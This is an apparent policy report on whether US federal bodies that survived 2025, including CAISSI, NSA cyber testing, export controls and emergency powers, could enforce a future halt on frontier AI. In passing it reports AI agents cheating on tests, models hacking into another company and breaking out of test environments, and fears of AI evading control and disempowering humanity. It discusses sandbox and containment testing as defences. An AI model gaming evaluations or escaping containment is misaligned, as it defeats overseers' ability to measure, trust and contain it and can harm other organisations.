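# Could Surviving US Federal AI Institutions Enforce a Future Halt?

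## What a federal halt on AI would require, and what survived 2025

A halt on artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding government ban on training AI models above a stated level of capability or computing power. Some versions also ban companies from deploying such models. A slowdown is any binding government measure that delays work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, without stopping it. A company's decision to shelve one of its own models is neither, because its competitors can continue and the company can reverse the decision at any time.

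Calls for a halt come largely from people who doubt that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, will succeed before those systems become too capable to control. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that AI able to do AI research could set off a feedback loop in which each generation speeds up the next, leaving the world little time to prepare. They fear that such systems could disempower humanity while pursuing goals nobody intended. They also fear engineered weapons, a war that grows out of an arms race, and a small group using AI to lock in its own power. They concede that a halt would delay some benefits and greatly expand government authority over the technology.

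In a speech on 1 December 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds. Alongside the speech, Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cited a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

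Since January 2025, the Trump administration has removed limits on AI development and promoted its growth, an approach that critics and some supporters call accelerationist. But the government still has a centre that tests models, a set of export controls on chips, and a Korean War-era law for directing private industry, among other things. Whether anyone could use these to enforce a halt depends on what a halt would involve in practice.

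### Capacity, authority and will

To act, a government needs capacity (staff, skill and data), legal authority and political will, and it can easily have one without the others. Sanders has the will but not the authority, since only the President can declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* the day after Sanders's declaration. From January 2027 Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him, which brings a statute somewhat closer, but a bill would still need to pass the House and get the President's signature.

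The will to halt AI can also arrive much faster than the other two. Barnett and colleagues describe a "last-minute wake-up", in which world leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done serious harm. Governments then have to deal with the emergency and set up worldwide monitoring of computing power immediately afterwards. They would not have two years to create and staff an agency, so they would have to use the inspectors and statutes they already had. This is the main reason to care about what survived 2025. Barnett and colleagues warn that without serious preparation, a halt will be difficult even if the will for one appears.

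### Training, chips and computing power

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Shorter rounds of post-training then shape the model's behaviour or add skills. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. All of this happens on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. Developers of frontier models connect many thousands of these chips in data centres. "Compute" means computing power.

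FLOP and FLOPS are easy to confuse. FLOP counts single arithmetic operations and measures the size of a whole training run, while FLOPS counts operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites 10^25 FLOP for a run and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster as typical figures at which regulatory proposals begin closer scrutiny. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOPS would reach the training threshold in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical speed, so the run would take longer, but probably still days. An official who first hears of such a run when it starts would have very little time to act.

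Most plans for a halt work through compute because it is the easiest ingredient to find and count. Chips are physical objects made in a few dozen advanced factories (fabs), while algorithms and finished weights can be sent abroad by email. Compute also lets a regulator act early, because training compute can be estimated before a run begins. A test of dangerous capabilities has to wait until there is a model to test, and even then it can miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. Developers have also relied heavily on compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold per year.

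Controlling compute has two weaknesses. The first is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit regularly, using broad capability tests to decide how far. That seems workable, although a compute rule would still depend partly on evaluating models. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a limit on training does little about a dangerous model that has already been trained. Authorities would then have to restrict inference and post-training, and if the weights had leaked, they might have to do so on machines they didn't know about.

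### The five jobs of a halt

Whatever its exact form, a federal halt would need people to do five jobs:

1. See who is training what, where, and on how many chips.
2. Judge which models or training runs are dangerous enough to stop.
3. Give a lawful order to stop them.
4. Enforce that order at data centres and inside companies.
5. Extend it abroad, so that the work does not simply move.

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the same requirements into governance, enforcement and verification. They compare these to taxation, in which legislators write the tax code, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later check the books. A finer division suits the US government better because the officials who can test a model mostly can't order a company to do anything, and a separate body of law governs the government's reach abroad.

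Barnett and colleagues supply the most useful inventory of practical measures. They list 35 and grade the technology behind each one. "High" readiness means that no technological hurdle stands in the way. "Medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "Low" means that not even a working prototype exists and important details remain undefined. Fifteen of the 35 get High, twelve Medium and eight Low. Sorted by job, the main ones look like this:

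| Job | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; mandatory reports on capabilities; protected channels for whistleblowers | Gathering chips into declared data centres; auditors inside companies | Chips that report their own location; automated auditors |
| Judging | Outside or government testing of models; compute thresholds | Capability thresholds | |
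| Enforcing | Continuous monitoring of data centres; limits on open release of weights; access for selected users only | Security for weights and for algorithmic secrets | Usage limits inside the chip; models that run only on particular hardware |
| Extending abroad | Watching for new fabs; shutting fabs down verifiably; espionage | Control of chipmaking equipment and materials; inspecting fabs | Checking that new chips contain the agreed control hardware |

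The lawful order has no row because the inventory covers technical measures, not legal ones. That gap matters because the left-hand column is mostly ordinary administrative work. Customs services already track shipments, and inspectors already walk through factories. For a halt inside the United States, the technology therefore looks like the smaller problem. An agency would need a statute that lets it demand the report or enter the building, and enough competent people to send.

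Barnett and colleagues describe their grades as preliminary best estimates, and they grade only the technology. Verifiably shutting down a fab gets High because satellites and electricity meters can confirm that it has stopped, but that does not mean China would agree to a shutdown. Barnett and colleagues also find that most of the halt plans they examined rely on something now at Low readiness. Much of what is in the Low column would let outsiders check or limit chip use remotely, so it probably matters most for the fifth job, where American inspectors may not be allowed in.

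How much of each job a government must do depends on the plan. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades, partly through national licensing tied to compute thresholds. This requires a government to do a great deal of the first three jobs. Barnett and colleagues' own proposal for a moratorium on chip production requires less from the people who judge models, since it stops the making of new cutting-edge chips regardless of what buyers intend to do with them. But it relies on rival states being able to check each other's fabs, and it becomes less useful as the existing stock of chips grows. The forecasts Barnett and colleagues used in 2025 had AI compute growing tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's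 most destabilising projects, with export controls to keep chips from rogue actors. Every plan in the comparison needs substantial control over compute.

Emergencies are a partial exception to this planning. Barnett and colleagues think it would be technically fairly straightforward to shut down a dangerous system that is running only in data centres. If the system has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down.

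### The policy turn, January 2025 to December 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, in an order that also revoked other Biden measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both dates.

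Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and told his advisers to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, in a clause that the Benton Institute reprints under the same title. Rescission therefore left undecided what would happen to some of the bodies and rules connected to the Biden order, and some of them survived the review.

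The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of the period, describes the plan as explicitly deregulatory and quotes its line that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Yet the plan kept both export controls on AI hardware and voluntary government testing of frontier models. In December 2025 the White House (2025) published another order, in which Trump called his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

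The testing centre's name has changed with the mood. The Commerce Department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, then dropped "safety" in 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last duty could conflict with any future role in extending a halt to other countries.

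Federal intervention gradually returned in 2026. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, calls a scaled-back version. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests, which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

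The access is voluntary, and one clause of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The clause covers only that section, and a later provision preserves the authority that other laws already give agencies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those laws, export control, in an order that led Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. Spencer Fane sees that episode as contradicting the principles of the voluntary approach. As policy it surely did, though the text of Trump's order disclaimed only a new power and kept existing ones.

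The voluntary scheme started poorly. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the scheme relied on existing appropriations, and that its funding and the division of technical work remained unclear. The 1 August deadline for the classified tests passed without a publicly confirmed framework. Two days later, five senators wrote to the administration asking, among other things, which legal authorities it meant to invoke when it restricted a model.

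On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434 (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). It told every federal department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), so the order changes no agency's powers. It also gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

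For now, superintelligence (SI) has the same legal definition that AI had. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, including a spam filter. Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence in the sense of something beyond human ability. A bill that borrowed the executive branch's definition would outlaw a good deal of office software, so drafters will have to write their own. Agencies have not settled into the new vocabulary either, and Giella found both "AI" and "SI" on the same State Department page.

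In early October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The week before, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which the industry would in effect police itself. By then the administration had shown that it would restrict a particular model when alarmed, but it still preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules.

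### What remains

Several of the surviving powers belong to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It decides which chips need a licence to go abroad. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once, without public rulemaking. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so such a letter can restrict what a company shares with foreign employees in its own offices. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct and support private industry for national defence, and other statutes give him powers once he declares an emergency.

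On paper, these bodies and powers match the five jobs as follows. A dash means the job falls outside the main role of that body or power.

| Body or power | Seeing | Judging | Ordering | Enforcing | Extending abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Models that companies share voluntarily | Unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | – | – | Tests of foreign models |
| NSA and partner agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Models that developers submit before wider release | Classified cyber tests | – | – | – |
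| BIS controls on chip exports | Licence applications | – | Licence requirements for chips | Penalties for unlicensed exports | Limits on foreign access to chips |
| BIS "is informed" letters and the deemed-export rule | – | – | Immediate licence requirement for one company | Penalties for unlicensed release | Foreign users and foreign staff |
| Defense Production Act | Demands for information from industry | – | Directions to companies | Penalties for disobedience | – |
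| Presidential emergency powers | – | – | Restrictions during a declared emergency | Penalties for violations | Controls on dealings with foreigners |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign AI projects | – | – | – | Checks on what other countries are doing |

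## Federal testing of frontier models

In a halt, CAISSI and, for cyber capability, the NSA and its partner agencies would be the first to judge which models are dangerous. Neither group can stop a model, and developers are free to refuse to work with either.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under the Biden order that Trump later rescinded. Leading developers volunteered to share details of their models with it and to follow government guidelines on testing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the testing public or cover other frontier developers.

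Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the institute kept testing models after Trump returned to office, although observers had expected it to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The main loss was alignment, which means building human values into models. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift across federal policy from AI safety, which included alignment, to AI security, which means protecting systems from threats such as cyberattacks.

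NIST now has CAISI concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A chemist can check whether a model's recipe would work, but demonstrating in advance that a model would escape its operators' control is much harder, and that is the danger that most worries people who want a halt. The words "such as" leave a willing director some room to test for that danger too.

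On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Meta appears in neither set. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models.

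### How a test works

A test begins when a developer chooses to hand over a model. Developers often supply a version with weakened or missing safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. These versions help testers measure what the model can do, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and anyone who stole its weights could remove the refusals.

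The evaluators then set the model tasks, often using a benchmark, a standard test with a fixed way of scoring. According to IFP, this takes a lot of labour because results depend heavily on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps, so evaluators have to try many setups to find out what the model can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, since a high score may come from brute force and a low one from a badly written question. AI agents can also cheat on tests, as CAISI discusses on its research blog. A test shows only what the evaluators managed to get the model to do, and its real ability may be greater.

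Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, in classified facilities where necessary. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The testing shows officials what the model can do and the developer what might need fixing.

After that, the developer need not fix the problem, delay the release or even reply. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". Developers have had some reason to take an alarming result seriously since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, but CAISI itself cannot impose such controls.

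The centre has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026. It can test these models without anyone's permission when their developers publish the weights. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, credits the centre with finding significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and so helping American businesses avoid them (Budd, 2026).

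DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, shows the method in more detail. Scale AI developed it in partnership with CAISSI and published it in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous because the same process could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train their models on them.

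Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

For a halt, the finding about refusals is probably more useful than the scores. It suggests that safeguards don't match the level of danger, even when the model can identify it. The 67% is harder to use because officials would want to know how much further a novice gets with the model than without it (what researchers call uplift), and the share of chemistry questions a model gets right is only indirect evidence of that. A score also doesn't indicate where to set the threshold. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop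 that the policy decisions have to come from the government.

### Money, staff and directors

The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, and IFP puts it at $15 million. The lower figure matches the up to $10 million that Congress appropriated for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was spread over 2025 and 2026. The 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the lower figure is probably closer to what the centre has now.

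| Yearly sum | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited centre that runs basic tests |
| $27 million | The President's budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything the AI Action Plan assigns to the centre |
| $850 million | US spending if it matched the UK institute's share of the government budget |

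According to the Associated Press, the UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the funding of CAISI, although most frontier developers are American.

The budget also limits staff. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contractors. Those employees would have to run cyber, biological and chemical tests on American models, assess Chinese models, and work on international standards.

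The federal government was unprepared when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in models' ability to carry out cyberattacks by themselves. IFP recounts that in the days after their release, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. IFP argues that this shows the need to fund CAISSI properly. But experts had warned of such models for more than a year, and a testing centre already existed, so a bigger budget would help only if somebody acted on the results.

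The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked a replacement while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). In November the centre still had no permanent director.

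Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that in June 2026 administration officials directed the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new order, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd wrote to the White House later that month asking that the centre be free to publish where possible, because open findings help outside researchers. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

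The stop was not quite complete. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. Officials may be letting the centre criticise Chinese models while holding back results on American ones, though a single assessment is weak evidence of this.

### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn of 2026 someone in the administration asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

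Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings on cyberattacks and bioweapons to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, told the Associated Press that she hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think a centre closer to Trump could gain prominence and perhaps funding.

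CAISI had little independence even before the new arrangement. It sits in a department whose secretary answers to the President, and it had already stopped most of its publishing on instructions from superiors. The Associated Press story contains no example of an altered finding. The new arrangement could still make it harder for bad news to reach Congress or other agencies before the White House decides how to handle it.

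Critics underrate the case for added standing, at least in an emergency. A warning from a small office inside NIST might take weeks to reach anyone able to act, and a direct line to the White House would shorten that. The extra money is less certain because Congress sets the appropriation, but IFP points out that the administration could move funds on its own. For example, it could draw on NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which is flexible.

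### The classified track

Executive Order 14409 created a second route, which covers only cyber capability. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. NIST's director is only consulted on the scheme's design, and the order does not mention CAISI. According to BGR, even the Commerce Department's consulting role was added late.

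A participating developer asks the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can offer the 30 days of early access. The developer also works with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next. These might be power companies or banks that want to fix their software before criminals can use the model to attack it.

According to BGR, the draft that Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days for testing, while some industry officials had wanted 14. Even 90 days would have been a short slowdown. The order's 30 days are also counted back from a release date that the developer chooses, and the order does not require the developer to postpone that date if the NSA finds a serious danger just before release.

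Both the benchmarks and the threshold are secret. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a published list would give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to pass. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to defend, because developers can't plan around it if they don't know what it is.

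In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert in a position to catch its mistakes. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another layer of assessment would take time and money, and it would surely use up part of a 30-day window.

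The NSA shares responsibility for the benchmarks and the threshold with the Treasury and CISA, but it may get little help from them in practice. The Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The Treasury knows a lot about banks but is unlikely to have many experts in hacking. Liu's criticism therefore seems right about how the scheme is likely to work. It would matter far more in a halt, because a wrong designation could then end a project worth billions of dollars or let a dangerous one continue, whereas now it delays a developer by a month at most.

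### The framework of August 2026

The voluntary framework that governs this access is not classified, but the White House has not published it. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that the framework was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework at a meeting in Washington to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those who attended agreed to the arrangement.

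Most of what outsiders know comes from people at or near that meeting. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, they described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit how many employees could use it, and log who did. Officials from across the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

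The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This is a strange gap for a national security scheme, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model from its servers.

A month later, developers still did not know how to start a review or who would carry it out. Companies were relying on their memory of the document because officials had not let anyone at the August meeting scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One person said the official definition of a frontier model amounted to "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

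Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

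The government began reviewing models before the framework was in place. Forlini notes that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to a cyber model the same month. Such cooperation can work well while companies want to stay on good terms with Washington, but no developer has yet refused a long delay that the government wanted.

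### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
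2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, as well as stopping models from breaking into systems in ways nobody intended. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such incidents by then. On paper, the accord therefore covers both alignment and the training period, the two subjects on which federal testing is weakest.

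But the audit reports go to the company's own board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The Associated Press found that his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. If Congress did so and had the auditors report to CAISSI as well, the small centre would receive information from inside every large developer at fairly low cost.

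### How the tests could serve a halt

Either track could produce evidence that triggers a halt. If CAISSI's evaluators got a model to design a working pathogen, or the NSA found one that could shut down a power grid unaided, officials would have the sort of concrete evidence that can persuade a President to act. But the evidence would arrive late, because companies at the August meeting heard that the government preferred models as close to public release as possible, when the training run is largely over. A bad result could still justify banning the next, larger run if the developer has not already begun it.

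A model that a developer keeps to itself might also never reach the NSA, because the 30-day window opens only when a company plans to release a model to others. This should be the most worrying gap for anyone who fears a feedback loop in AI research, since such a loop could run for months before there was a product to release.

The tests could also help to define what a halt covers. The existing category of "covered frontier model" would need major changes before a halt could use it, though drafters might be tempted to reuse it unchanged in an emergency. It depends on cyber capability, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it, and the August framework excludes open models. Capability tests also cannot determine which training runs to forbid, so a ban on training would probably have to use a compute threshold. CAISSI could help to set that threshold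 by estimating how much compute went into the models in which dangerous abilities first appeared.

Deciding when to lift a halt would be the hardest task. One demonstration of a dangerous ability is enough to justify a stop, but even many failed attempts to produce one may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. They would need evidence that people could control the next generation of models, and CAISSI's listed priorities do not include gathering it. Independence would matter more in this decision than in the decision to impose the halt, because companies would be losing money every week and the White House office receiving CAISSI's informal reports would be under pressure to get favorable results.

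The NSA would face its own conflict of interest in judging whether to keep advanced models switched off, because it would also want to use them. Three days after signing the June order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Compulsory access and missing tests

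The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to participate, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short. Developers also have reason to decline because they may face probing questions about their architecture and training data. According to CGTN (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the June order a step in the right direction but wants the government to have the power to block unacceptably dangerous releases.

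Egan, Michaels and Withers expected voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient as transparency became more costly for companies (*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Center for a New American Security, 2025). They proposed that the White House science office prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary access failed. Preparing the plan early suits a sudden halt, because officials could argue about the details before the emergency. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) likewise treats the June framework as a possible foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Whether a President could make testing compulsory without Congress depends on the Defense Production Act and on emergency powers.

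Congress has moved slowly to strengthen the centre. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it much harder for a Commerce secretary to abolish the centre or quietly change its purpose, but Congress would still need to vote separately to provide the money. The EPIC Act, also pending, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. Their donations might pay for fellowships, but it would be awkward for companies to fund the people who judge their models.

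Tests for loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and evades their attempts to stop it, have started to attract support. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and to test whether models can escape a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers try them out (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, a House AI bill (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

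OpenAI has proposed that the centre measure the feedback loop in AI research, which it calls recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as part of a package in which Congress would write several state AI laws into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI therefore has a commercial interest in the deal, but the measurement is still a good idea, because a test of self-improvement would come closer than any chemistry benchmark to measuring the danger that a halt is supposed to prevent.

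Models have now broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, so loss of control is arguably a "demonstrable" risk, and CAISSI might not need a new mandate to begin testing for it. It would need people who can design such tests, and with a budget of $10 million a year, it would have to take them off other work.

Officials also do not regularly see models during training. The June order lets a developer ask about a model "under development", but the administration encouraged late submissions, and the September accord leaves monitoring during training to the companies. If a developer does not disclose a training run, neither CAISSI nor the NSA's testers will learn of it from their own tests.

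## What the government knows about large training runs

From January 2024, the largest developers had to tell the Commerce Department which models they were training and what they planned to train next. Trump ended this requirement almost a year later, on his first day back in office, and nothing comparable has replaced it.

### The 2023 reporting duty

The duty came from section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). It applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition included models that would help non-experts make biological weapons and models that evade human control through deception.

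Each company had to report any training under way or planned, who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which people look for ways to make a model do harm. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

The order set thresholds in compute until Commerce could define better ones. BIS, which ran the scheme, later proposed to change some of them:

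| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in one training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second at its theoretical peak | More than 10^20 |
| Network between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
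| Site | A single data centre | No such condition |

The network speeds matter because chips constantly exchange results during training, so a warehouse full of unconnected chips can't train one large model. Dropping the single-site condition would have let BIS cover a cluster spread over several buildings.

Biden also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computing power to train a large model. That part of the order relied on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. Commerce had a draft by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

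BIS sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. By October, companies had told Commerce about their safety tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were.

### The quarterly reports

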